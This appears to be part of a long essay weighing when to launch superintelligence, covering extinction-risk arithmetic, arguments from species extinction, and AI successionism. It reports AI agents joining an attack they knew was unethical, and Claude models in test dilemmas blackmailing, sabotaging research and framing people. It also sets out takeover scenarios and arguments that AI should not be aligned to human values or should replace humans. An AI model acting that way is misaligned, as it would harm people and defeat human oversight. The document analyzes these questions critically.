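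People can give future generations some weight without letting them outweigh everyone now alive. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that the claims of existing people could take priority. In the example with a 20% launch risk and a 0.1% background risk, the best wait is about 6.6 years if humanity's chance of survival counts as much as the expected life years of people now alive, measured as a share of 1,400. It is about 21 years if survival counts ten times as much. Someone who is unsure which moral view is right might also choose a date in this range, to give each view some weight.

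### Whether the future is too speculative to count

Bostrom's estimates of future lives depend on people settling other galaxies with technology that doesn't exist yet. Even if this is possible, humanity may not last long enough to do it. *High risk, low reward*, a summary of work by the philosopher David Thorstad, explains that a high risk of extinction makes preventing one disaster less valuable, because another may soon follow. For example, if humanity had a 20% chance of dying out in every century, it would survive only about four more centuries on average. Preventing extinction this year would then save a few centuries of human life rather than billions of years.

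Preventing extinction has enormous value only if the danger is temporary. People who believe it is temporary call the present a "time of perils", after which they expect the risk to fall close to zero. The survival rule is based on a strong version of the same assumption, that a successful launch ends all other extinction risk.

If superintelligence would reduce the background risk by less than assumed so far, the future is less valuable, and an early launch is less attractive to people who care only about survival. Suppose it would only halve the risk, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, and the aim is to maximize the number of years humanity lasts. The launch threshold then falls from 0.94% to 0.47%, and the best wait grows from 29 years to about 36. If superintelligence would not reduce the background risk at all, launching it would not help humanity last longer, so by this measure there would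 be no reason to take the risk.

The case for giving up some lives now to protect the future also doesn't require an astronomical number of future people. In the earlier example, a ten-year delay lowered the launch risk by one percentage point but lost up to 540 million more living people than it saved. To offset a loss of 540 million, survival would have to lead to at least 54 billion future lives, because the delay saves one percent of them. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take roughly four centuries. If a trillion people would live in the future, each of their lives would have to count for only about 5% as much as a life today. This case still assumes that humanity would otherwise last for centuries, which some people doubt because most species have died out.

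## The argument that extinction matters less because most species have died out

More than 99% of species that have ever existed are extinct, according to *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). People draw different conclusions from this about humanity. Some call human extinction natural, inevitable, or no more important than the end of any other species. Others think humanity has little time left anyway, so a failed launch of superintelligence would destroy a much smaller future than Bostrom's estimates suggest. A few use the same fossil record to argue that superintelligence is especially dangerous.

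### What the fossils show

In *Q&A*, a short article on extinctions, May (2012) gives an average lifespan of about one million years for mammal species and 11 million for invertebrate species. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* gives about 2.3 million years for North American mammal species of the past 66 million years. *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 to 315,000 years old, depending on which fossils count as the earliest members.

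We can't work out how long humanity has left by subtracting its age from the average lifespan of a species, which would give about 700,000 years. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that a group's chance of dying out does not depend on how long it has existed, a pattern that *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* calls the law of constant extinction. If this holds for humans, and their yearly risk of extinction is one in a million, they can expect another million years whatever their age.

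Many extinct species also left descendants. Paleontologists identify fossil species mainly by their shape, so when a population changes enough, they give it a new name and the old species disappears from the record. Biologists call this pseudo-extinction. May's example is *Eohippus*, which evolved through a series of differently named species into today's horse.

Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues (2018) explain in *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* that extinction rates estimated from fossils include species that died out without descendants, turned into one new species or split into two. Suppose that, in a group of 100 species, ten die out without descendants over a million years, six turn into new species and four split. The fossils would show 20 extinctions, but only ten lines of descent would have ended. The other ten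 would be pseudo-extinctions. *Forty years later*, a review of mass extinctions, describes the fossil record as "likely replete with pseudo-extinction", but adds that this probably does not distort the overall patterns much.

If a superintelligence killed everyone, humans would have no descendants. The history of the horse, in which earlier species died out but left descendants, therefore doesn't show how bad that would be, unless AI counts as the next step in evolution, as some people believe.

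### That extinction is natural

The simplest argument from the fate of other species is:

1. Nearly all species die out, so extinction is a normal part of nature.
2. What is normal in nature is not bad.
3. So human extinction would not be bad.

Hardly anyone would accept step 2 in other cases. For most of history, parents commonly lost children to natural causes such as smallpox, and those deaths were terrible. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) counts the eradication of smallpox and the rise in lifespans from roughly 30 years to over 70 among humanity's achievements. Few people would call these mistakes on the grounds that early death is natural.

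Whether an event is natural can matter for blame. Nobody is at fault when an asteroid hits, but launching superintelligence would be a decision. May points out that humans differ from earlier causes of extinction because they know what they are doing and could stop.

May was writing about the harm that people do to other species, which the argument from nature would also excuse. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900, compared with about seven expected at the natural rate it uses. Anyone who thinks people were wrong to wipe out the passenger pigeon accepts that an extinction can be bad even though most species die out.

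### That extinction is inevitable

A second argument concerns timing:

1. Every species dies out eventually, and humans will too.
2. If something bad will happen whatever anyone does, its date makes little difference.
3. So it matters little whether humanity dies out this century or in a million years.

This argument is harder to dismiss. According to The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, the critic Adam Kirsch called the "logic of impermanence" behind it "hard to refute" in a 2023 book. In *A good exit*, Handfield accepts step 1 because the stars will eventually go out and leave too little energy for life. Avoiding extinction can therefore only delay it.

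The philosopher James Lenman defended a version of step 2 in *On becoming extinct* (2002). He argued that the last generation will suffer a particular misfortune, because nobody will carry on its projects. Some generation has to suffer this, and delaying extinction only changes which one, so in Lenman's words, quoted by Handfield, it makes "no very obvious difference" from an impersonal standpoint when extinction happens.

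Everyone dies eventually, but that does not excuse killing anyone. Handfield explains that death usually harms people by depriving them of good things they would otherwise have had, and a death at 30 deprives them of more than a death at 90. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Launching a superintelligence that killed all 8.3 billion people would take away about 330 billion years of life, even if something else was certain to end humanity a few centuries later.

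How bad extinction is for the last generation can also vary. The last people might be few, or might choose not to have children and die peacefully of old age, whereas a deadly launch of superintelligence would kill billions of people who expected to live for decades more. Handfield adds that each generation in danger of being the last has its own reason to postpone extinction. The people who become the last generation instead cannot complain about the postponement, since they would not have existed without it.

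The date of extinction also determines how many people live before it. If humanity lasted another million years at today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 130 trillion more people would be born. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of the deaths it involves can ignore these extra births, but on any view that counts the lost future, extinction this century would be far worse than extinction a million years from now.

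Handfield does think extinction could eventually become desirable. Future people might have lives so wretched that they would be better off not existing, and the longer humanity lasts, the more likely this is to happen at some point. If so, humanity should not necessarily try to last as long as possible. But that is no reason to risk extinction now, when most people want to go on living.

As IAI, a philosophy website, puts it in an article on extinction, "While extinction of a species is inevitable, its timing is not."

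### That humans are one species among millions

The remaining argument is about how much humans matter compared with everything else alive:

1. Humans are one species among millions.
2. The end of one species among millions is no great loss.
3. So the end of humans would be no great loss.

Step 2 sounds plausible for an obscure beetle, but counting species leaves out how many individuals die and what their lives are like. The destruction of Tokyo would be a catastrophe because of the people who live there, even though the world has thousands of other cities. Similarly, the existence of millions of other species would not make up for the deaths of eight billion people.

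*The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, an essay on the blog The Philosopher's Beard, makes the subtler argument that a species is only a convenient way of grouping similar creatures, so it has no life of its own and no interest in surviving. This may be right, but the essay accepts that people care about their children and their countries, which would also end if there were no more humans. Its example of a harmless extinction is a gradual change into some post-human form over thousands or millions of years, which would be a pseudo-extinction. The essay's reason for not being attached to the name *Homo sapiens* is therefore not a reason for people to tolerate a launch that might kill them.

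Humans also do things that no other known species does, such as the science, art, philosophy and moral reasoning that Klotz mentions. The essay's reply is that things would still matter to other creatures after humans were gone, as sunlight matters to plants. That is true, but it would not replace what humans do. The reply also depends on other life surviving. If an AI's industry made Earth uninhabitable, as MIRI imagines, most animals would die too.

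### If humanity has little time left anyway

A stronger argument accepts that extinction is bad and questions only how much it would destroy. David Thorstad sets out the mathematics in *High risk, low reward*. Let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century and *v* the value of one century of human life. If neither ever changes:

Expected value of the future = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

When the risk is small, this is roughly 1/*r* centuries. A risk of 20% gives four centuries, 1% gives 99, and 0.1% gives nearly a thousand.

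Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save. Surviving the century is worth *v* ÷ *r*, counting the century itself and everything after it, and halving the risk raises the chance of survival by *r* ÷ 2. The product is half of *v*, so halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk.

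This could change whether a delay is worthwhile. At today's birth rate, about 13 billion people are born each century, so a constant 20% risk of extinction per century leaves an expected 52 billion future people. The ten-year delay discussed earlier, which lowered the launch risk by one percentage point, was worthwhile only if at least 54 billion future lives were expected, so it would fall just short. With a 1% risk per century, the expected number would be about 1.3 trillion, and the delay would easily be worthwhile.

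However, the fate of other species does not support a figure as high as 20%. If a mammal species lasts a million years on average, its extinction risk is about 0.01% a century. At that rate, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more centuries. Anyone who expects a short future has to base that on dangers people have created, which might not last.

### Whether the risk will fall

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that it is wrong to assume extinction risk stays constant, because superintelligence is a transition risk, which humanity has to survive only once. Suppose launching superintelligence this century has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and the extinction risk afterwards is 0.1% a century. Humanity's expected future is then about 800 centuries, compared with four if the 20% risk returned every century.

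Uncertainty about the risk also makes a long future more likely. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of that rate, the chance would be about 37%. Someone who finds both rates equally plausible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%.

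Thorstad agrees that the future could be very valuable if the danger is temporary, but only if it ends soon. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has a 64% chance of surviving until Monday and good reason to be careful. If the same daily danger lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time they had. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if the risk eventually falls to 0.1% a century.

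| Length of the dangerous period | Value of the cut, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 |

If the risk fell only to 1%, the cut would be worth just 1.6 centuries even with a two-century dangerous period.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far or fast enough, and finds too little detail in the accounts of writers who hope humanity will become wiser. Greater unity, for example, would give leaders more people to protect, but for the leaders of a country with 5% of the world's population, a united world would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than that could achieve.

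He also criticizes Aschenbrenner's early version of the argument that richer societies will pay for more safety. In that model, danger comes from consumption, but the greatest dangers may come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a device that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also send them toward it.

But Thorstad leaves to a footnote the important possibility that AI might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilization under a single authority that can manage the other risks. If a successful launch of superintelligence would end that period, a failed launch would destroy an enormous future. If the other dangers would continue even after a successful launch, less is at stake, but there is also less reason to launch.

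In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog also replies that even a 0.01% chance of 10^52 future people amounts to 10^48 expected people, so the future would still be enormously valuable if it were worth 100 times less. The arithmetic is right, but by the same reasoning a tiny chance of a vast future would outweigh almost anything else.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* uses less extreme numbers, suggesting a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A 5% chance that the risk will soon settle at 0.01% a century adds about 500 centuries to the expected future, even if the other possibilities add almost nothing. When a reader asked why the figure was 5% instead of 0.5% or 50%, the author said it was a subjective judgment. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust astronomical estimates, but it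 implies a small expected future only for people who are nearly certain that the risk will stay high.

### How natural risk compares with estimates for AI

Since humans have never died out, nobody can measure their extinction rate directly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead work out which rates would make 200,000 years of survival too unlikely. With a constant yearly risk *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is:

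e^(−*μt*)

If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the real risk is probably lower than that too. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the 1 in 87,000 limit becomes 1 in 870,000.

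The table compares these limits with some of the estimates given earlier, spreading each forecast evenly over the years it covers.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of extinction | Average time left at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, almost certain limit | Under 1 in 14,000 | Over 14,000 years |
| Natural causes, likely limit | Under 1 in 87,000 | Over 87,000 years |
| Natural causes, likely limit for *Homo* | Under 1 in 870,000 | Over 870,000 years |
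| Superforecasters in 2022, any cause | About 1 in 7,800 | About 7,800 years |
| Experts in 2022, any cause | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1,300 years |
| Hubinger in 2026, AI only | Over 1 in 100 | Under 100 years |

Even the superforecasters' estimate of the risk is about 11 times the likely natural limit, and Hubinger's is about 900 times. The last column should not be taken literally for AI, because the danger may pass after a successful launch.

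Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use nuclear war to show how easily a man-made danger can exceed the natural ones. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Even if only one in a thousand nuclear wars would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes.

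One objection to these limits is that only surviving species can calculate them. If science takes a long time to develop, any species that studies its own history must already have lasted a long time, however dangerous its world is. But if science can arise through a lucky step at any time, accounting for this bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, so they would have only a short history to study.

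The limits do not hold if science always takes a nearly fixed amount of time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, partly because some human communities began to make art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before the rest. The limits are also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, which do not depend on whether humans survived to study them.

Humans are probably harder to wipe out than a typical mammal. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across a wide range of environments, and that people can learn about threats and respond. But new technology may create dangers large enough to overcome these advantages. Humanity's long survival puts a limit only on risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, so it is not evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

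### What happened when more capable species arrived

*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, an online essay, treats past extinctions as a warning that a more intelligent newcomer can quickly eliminate its rivals, and that superintelligence might do the same to humans. Its evidence is that when humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there soon died out, especially those that competed with people. One commenter adds that our ancestors had perhaps a dozen humanlike relatives over the past several million years, all now extinct. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that our lineage probably drove some of them to extinction.

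Mammals as a whole have fared better. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* lists 351 mammal species that have died out in the past 126,000 years. About 5,000 remain, so even if humans caused all of those extinctions, about 93% of mammal species have survived. Large animals did better in Africa, where they had evolved alongside humans, and dogs have prospered as our partners. The paleontologist G. G. Simpson thought that direct competition between species rarely causes extinction, according to *Biological species is the only possible form of existence for higher organisms*. But a superintelligence could differ from any of these newcomers, and people might be more like its closest rivals than like the average mammal.

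Klotz sees intelligence as the danger. Horseshoe crabs, which lack general intelligence, have lasted over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, while humans have already invented ways to destroy themselves. Klotz argues that even a well-aligned artificial general intelligence would have the same problem. But the comparison is unfair because horseshoe crabs are a group of related species and humans are a single one. Humans are also the only example of a species with general intelligence, and they have not died out.

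Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries to turn such comparisons into probabilities. Estimates of the share of species that die out because a far more capable one arises range from 0% to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. Freitas-Groff combines these with other evidence, such as the record of past inventions, and estimates a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AI causes human extinction by 2070. The range is wide because the result depends on which cases seem most similar to AI and how much weight each gets.

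Freitas-Groff estimates from the same combined evidence that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources people now have, which gives more reason to worry about losing control to AI than about extinction. The history of other species does not show this difference by itself, because newcomers took over about 6% of the existing species' resources on average, close to the 7% figure for extinction.

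## Whether AI successors would make up for human extinction

Some people think humanity could die out and still leave descendants, as the early species in the horse's line did, by building AI to take its place. Successionism is the view that replacement by worthy AI would be acceptable or even good. If successionists are right, a launch that killed everyone would destroy less value than the earlier calculations suggest, because those calculations treat a future without humans as worth nothing.

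### Mind children and worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as writing that our genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves". He welcomed a future in which AIs, "the children of our minds", would flourish after biological life.

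Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, would not accept just any AI as humanity's successor. According to Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines a "worthy successor" as an entity that is more capable and intelligent than all of humanity, better at surviving, and therefore of greater moral value. That inference is doubtful, since a system could run every factory on Earth without feeling anything. But Faggella also wants successors to be conscious and able to generate themselves, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future*, and he warns that the current race to AGI is reckless. A successionist can therefore oppose an early launch because it might produce an unworthy successor. The cosmologist Martin Rees similarly tells Faggella, in *Martin Rees*, that people should step aside if the AIs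 are conscious.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a report by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "worthy successor", Faggella's phrase. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, did not want a successor and told the meeting that AI could remain "just a tool for us". Samuel reports that successionists think it is wrong to try to align AIs with human values, because AIs could become morally better than people. Acting on this view would mean abandoning much of the work meant to lower the launch risk.

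Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out people who want humanity to give way to transformed versions of themselves, created by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Many of these people reject the idea of being succeeded by separate AIs. Some public statements are hard to classify. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this as a call to replace humans, although Musk did not say whether people would still be around.

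A related view, handoverism, holds that humanity should give an extremely powerful AI lasting control. People would survive, but the handover might still be an existential catastrophe. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that an employee of a leading AI company said permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. An essay from the research organization Forethought is more positive, arguing that humanity should aim for the right kind of handover and worry mainly about the wrong kind. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejected handover in late November. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) doubts the denial because of Amodei's earlier writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders.

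### Whether succession is inevitable, and whether to welcome it

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from experience, makes two separate claims about succession. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that it is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organization runs the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
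3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He also claims that people should feel good about this. He sees understanding intelligence as a great success for science, and places it in a history of the universe that runs from stars to planets to life, and now to beings that life has designed. Designers could understand and improve their creations, whereas parents can have intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. He thinks people can choose whether to be proud of AIs as their offspring or horrified by them.

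The second claim does not follow from the first, because something inevitable can still be bad, and Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel agreed with all four steps but still wanted to influence what kind of AI took over, much as parents try to give their children good values. The steps also don't include dates, so someone who accepts them can still ask for another twenty years of safety work. Succession also need not mean that humans die out, since Sutton counts people who have enhanced their own minds with AI as possible successors.

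Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. A superintelligence that killed everyone would violate this principle. Yet Truthdig quotes Sutton as writing that "we should not resist" succession, even though AIs might displace us from existence. When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. His reply addresses only the value of human DNA, but most people who fear extinction do not want anyone to kill them or their families.

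### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), offers a more careful argument. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble human ones in every morally important way, including consciousness. The paper also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, bias and the decline that comes with age. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

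1. If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
2. Artificial beings could have much better lives than humans while using resources more efficiently.
3. We could let them replace us at a comparatively low cost to ourselves.
4. So we should let them replace us.

To defend the first step, Shiller points out that most people think it would be wrong to overheat the planet for our own profit. Climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so many of the people who suffered would not have existed under a different policy. Overheating the planet must therefore be wrong because we would be choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, not because we would be making those particular people worse off. Shiller argues that refusing to create a better future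 is hard to distinguish from this choice. Most large policies also do both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we might have to reject policies that were good overall.

One objection is that perfect beings would have shallow lives, because people find meaning in overcoming difficulties. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings limits and obstacles too.

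The third step is easier to dispute. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and imagines humanity shrinking over several generations or having artificial children instead of biological ones. The last humans would have artificial descendants for company. But the loss would not be small for someone who longed for grandchildren, or whose life's work was meant for later generations of people. The loss would be enormous if a superintelligence killed everyone, so Shiller's argument does not support a risky launch.

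The argument also depends on humans and artificial beings competing for the same resources. They might compete on Earth, but if civilization spread across many stars, as in Bostrom's early estimate, today's population could live around a single star, and little would be gained from humanity's disappearance.

Recent experience with AI is evidence against the assumption that human failings are easy to leave out of an AI. For instance, OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized it was unethical. Shiller's argument would apply only once developers could reliably choose an AI's character, and by then the launch risk would probably be much lower.

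### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want humanity to survive, but propose AI successors as a fallback if climate change or incurable viruses make extinction unavoidable. Humanoid robots would study particular people and learn their voices, tastes, memories and aims. Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* has a similar plan for a robot to learn to imitate a seriously ill girl and take her place. Humanity probably could not build billions of such robots, so Lavazza and Vilaça suggest an algorithm could help decide whom to copy and which traits to keep.

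They expect that these robots would probably not be conscious as humans are, and accept that the robots would preserve only part of what is valuable about human life. But the robots might still behave morally, and might one day restart biological life from chemicals and steer evolution back toward conscious beings.

The philosopher Alexandre Erler replied in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a short commentary. He worries that the plan accepts extinction too quickly, and that the effort might be better spent on preventing it. He grants that having no fallback could be irresponsible, since prevention might fail. But the plan works badly against a hostile superintelligence, which might want the successors' computing power for itself. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors could resist it. Erler answers that friendly AI strong enough to resist it should also be able to stop it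 from killing everyone.

Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the superintelligence might itself be a "super-successor", because humans would have built and taught it. Erler finds this unlikely. In the usual accounts of AI risk, developers build a powerful tool that pursues a goal in a way nobody wanted, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. Nobody would have designed such a system to have a life worth living, or to care about anything humans value.

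### Why an AI takeover is not like an asteroid

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks concern for the long-term future is a much weaker reason to delay AI than many people assume. The usual argument is Bostrom's point about astronomical waste, that extinction would lose far more future value than a delay would. Barnett replies that this makes sense for an asteroid, which could leave nobody behind to build a civilization, but an AI that killed everyone would presumably still exist and might settle the galaxy. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the eight billion people who died, but the universe might still fill with intelligent beings whose lives mattered.

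How much this weakens the case for delay depends on how valuable the AI civilization would be. In the earlier example, a ten-year delay saved an expected ten billion of a trillion future lives but lost up to 540 million more living people than it saved. Suppose that every launch that kills humanity leaves behind a lasting AI civilization, worth some fraction as much as the human future.

| Value of the AI civilization, compared with a human future | Future lives saved by the delay, or the equivalent | Net loss among living people | Overall result |
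|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 billion | 0.54 billion | Gain of 9.46 billion |
| 50% | 5 billion | 0.54 billion | Gain of 4.46 billion |
| 100% | None | 0.54 billion | Loss of 0.54 billion |

If an AI civilization would be as good as a human one, Barnett is right that the future gives no reason for delay. But the delay is worthwhile if the AI civilization would be less than about 95% as good, so somebody who thinks it would be half as good should still support the delay. This percentage matters more if the human future would be smaller. With only 100 billion future people, the delay is worthwhile if the AI civilization would have no value, but not quite worthwhile if it would be half as good as a human one.

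The best launch date also moves less than one might expect. At a 20% launch risk, the best wait for humanity's long-term survival was 29 years. If an AI civilization would be half as valuable as a human one, that wait falls to about 22 years. Halving what a failed launch would destroy has the same effect as halving the launch risk, which takes about six and a half years if progress reduces the risk by 10% a year. If an AI civilization would be 90% as valuable, the best wait is about seven years, and above about 95% it falls to zero.

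### What an AI civilization would be worth

Barnett argues that nobody has good evidence that an AI civilization would be worth less than a human one. It might be worth much more. If it were equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as a human future, it would be worth the same on average, and the case for delaying superintelligence for the sake of the future would disappear. A human future could also go badly. People have enslaved one another and made billions of animals suffer, which gives Barnett's view some support.

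The chances may not be so balanced, however. People know from their own lives that human existence can contain love, curiosity and pleasure, but an AI that killed everyone to pursue some goal might have no reason to create anything similar. It might cover planets with factories that made nothing anyone enjoyed. One of Barnett's critics argues that AIs will probably not share humans' many values, so a universe under their control would be worse by human standards. Barnett answers that this assumes human standards are the right ones. But a critic need not insist on human music or families, because a universe without happiness would be bad by almost anyone's standards.

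The AIs might also lack consciousness, the capacity to experience anything. Bostrom calls such a future a "Disneyland without children". Erler asks how many people would want to live extra years like a sleepwalker, even if they played chess brilliantly or wrote great novels that nobody would ever consciously read. If few would, a civilization of unconscious AIs probably has little value, however impressive its science.

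Barnett thinks it is a mistake to assume that only biological brains can be conscious. Many philosophers hold that consciousness depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of, so a computer that worked like a brain in the right ways would also have experiences. Even if this is true, a superintelligence might not work in those ways. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test for consciousness that asks a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experiences. They think advanced language models could easily pass it. A model trained on what people write about these subjects could answer well without having experiences of its own, so passing would be weak evidence of consciousness.

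Someone unsure can combine these doubts. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the AIs would be conscious and, if they were, a 50% chance that their civilization would be as good as a human one. If the AI civilization would otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value is 30% of the value of a human future. The ten-year delay then saves the equivalent of seven billion future lives, far more than it loses.

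Delay could also make the successors better, because researchers might learn which systems are conscious or how to give an AI kinder aims. Suppose the launch risk stays at 20%, but this research makes the AI civilization left after a failed launch worth 60% of a human future instead of 50%. The expected value of the future rises from 90% to 92%, as much as if safety work had cut the launch risk from 20% to 16%. A successionist who cares about quality therefore has a reason to wait even if nothing can make humans safer. Surviving humans could also create worthy successors later, whereas an AI that had killed everyone could not easily bring humanity back.

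Barnett objects that the long-term case for delay requires it to change the far future permanently, and that people are very bad at predicting such distant effects. If AI will eventually run the world anyway, a few more years of human control may make no difference. This objection is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know what will happen in a billion years. It is less serious if the first superintelligence could copy its goals into its successors and stop others from changing them, because those goals might then last a very long time. If the goals would drift instead, starting with better ones might matter little.

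### The charge of speciesism

Barnett suspects that many supporters of delay are motivated by speciesism, which means giving someone's interests less weight just because of their species. He compares AI replacing humanity with each human generation replacing the one before. In both cases, one group of intelligent beings disappears and another carries on. He thinks people who accept generational replacement but call replacement by AI an existential catastrophe must be placing special value on human biology.

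A superintelligence that killed humanity would differ from children who succeed their parents in a way that has nothing to do with biology, because children do not normally kill their parents to replace them. If a group of humans killed everyone else and founded a happier society, their victims would have the same complaint as the victims of a superintelligence. Patel made a related point about values to Sutton, that nobody would be comfortable handing the future to the Nazis just because they were human. People who judge successors by their behavior and values are not judging them by species.

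Barnett's charge does apply to some people. One critic told him that they would prefer human civilization to an AI civilization that had killed all of humanity, and that this preference was an important part of their values. Frick's view that humanity is valuable in itself may also favor humans over equally happy AIs. Such a preference could be a reasonable form of loyalty, like caring more about one's own family than about strangers. But the astronomical-waste argument appeals to impartial concern for well-being, so anyone who uses it must count the well-being of conscious AIs as fully as that of humans.

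AIs might even deserve more moral weight than people. In the essay *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some beings could matter more than humans, although most philosophers think none could. If such beings were possible, humans might owe them a great deal, but it would not follow that humans had to risk their lives to create them, any more than a couple must risk death to have an unusually gifted child.

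### What is left for people now alive

Barnett agrees that AI killing everyone now alive would be a disaster. But he thinks those deaths should be weighed against the deaths from disease and old age that will occur if AI comes later, without adding a huge number of future lives to one side. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point.

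Counting lives supports him in both cases. The first delay would save an expected 830 million people and lose at most 62 million. The second, the ten-year delay from the earlier example, could lose far more living people than it saves. Neither result depends on whether AIs are conscious or what they would do with the galaxy.

Counting this way does not always favor speed. At a 20% launch risk, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, and progress that cuts the risk by 10% a year would lower it by two points. Barnett favors acceleration partly because he thinks the risk is already very low and that delay would barely reduce it. Even if he is right about AI successors, supporters of delay can still disagree with him about how much a delay would reduce the risk.

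## Whether more time would make superintelligence safer

If Barnett is right about that, waiting would lose lives for almost no gain. Every timing model described so far depends on the rate of safety progress.

The table shows how fast the launch risk must fall each year for a short delay to be worthwhile. Two columns apply Bostrom's rule for people now alive, first with his background mortality of 2.5% a year and then with the more realistic 0.75%. The last column applies the survival rule, with a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year.

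| Launch risk today | People now alive, 2.5% mortality | People now alive, 0.75% mortality | Humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.6% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Nobody has measured how fast the risk actually falls each year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a guess that its author calls very uncertain: a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. At a 50% risk, one point a year is a relative fall of 2%, which is slightly too slow to justify a delay in the first column but more than fast enough in the other two.

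The steady pace of progress is also a guess. Progress might slow as researchers run out of easy problems, or speed up as more people join the field and learn which kind of AI will become superintelligent.

### What alignment training has achieved

Some of the most detailed evidence of progress comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how the company's older models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, where the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers gave versions of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often each version misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

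| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
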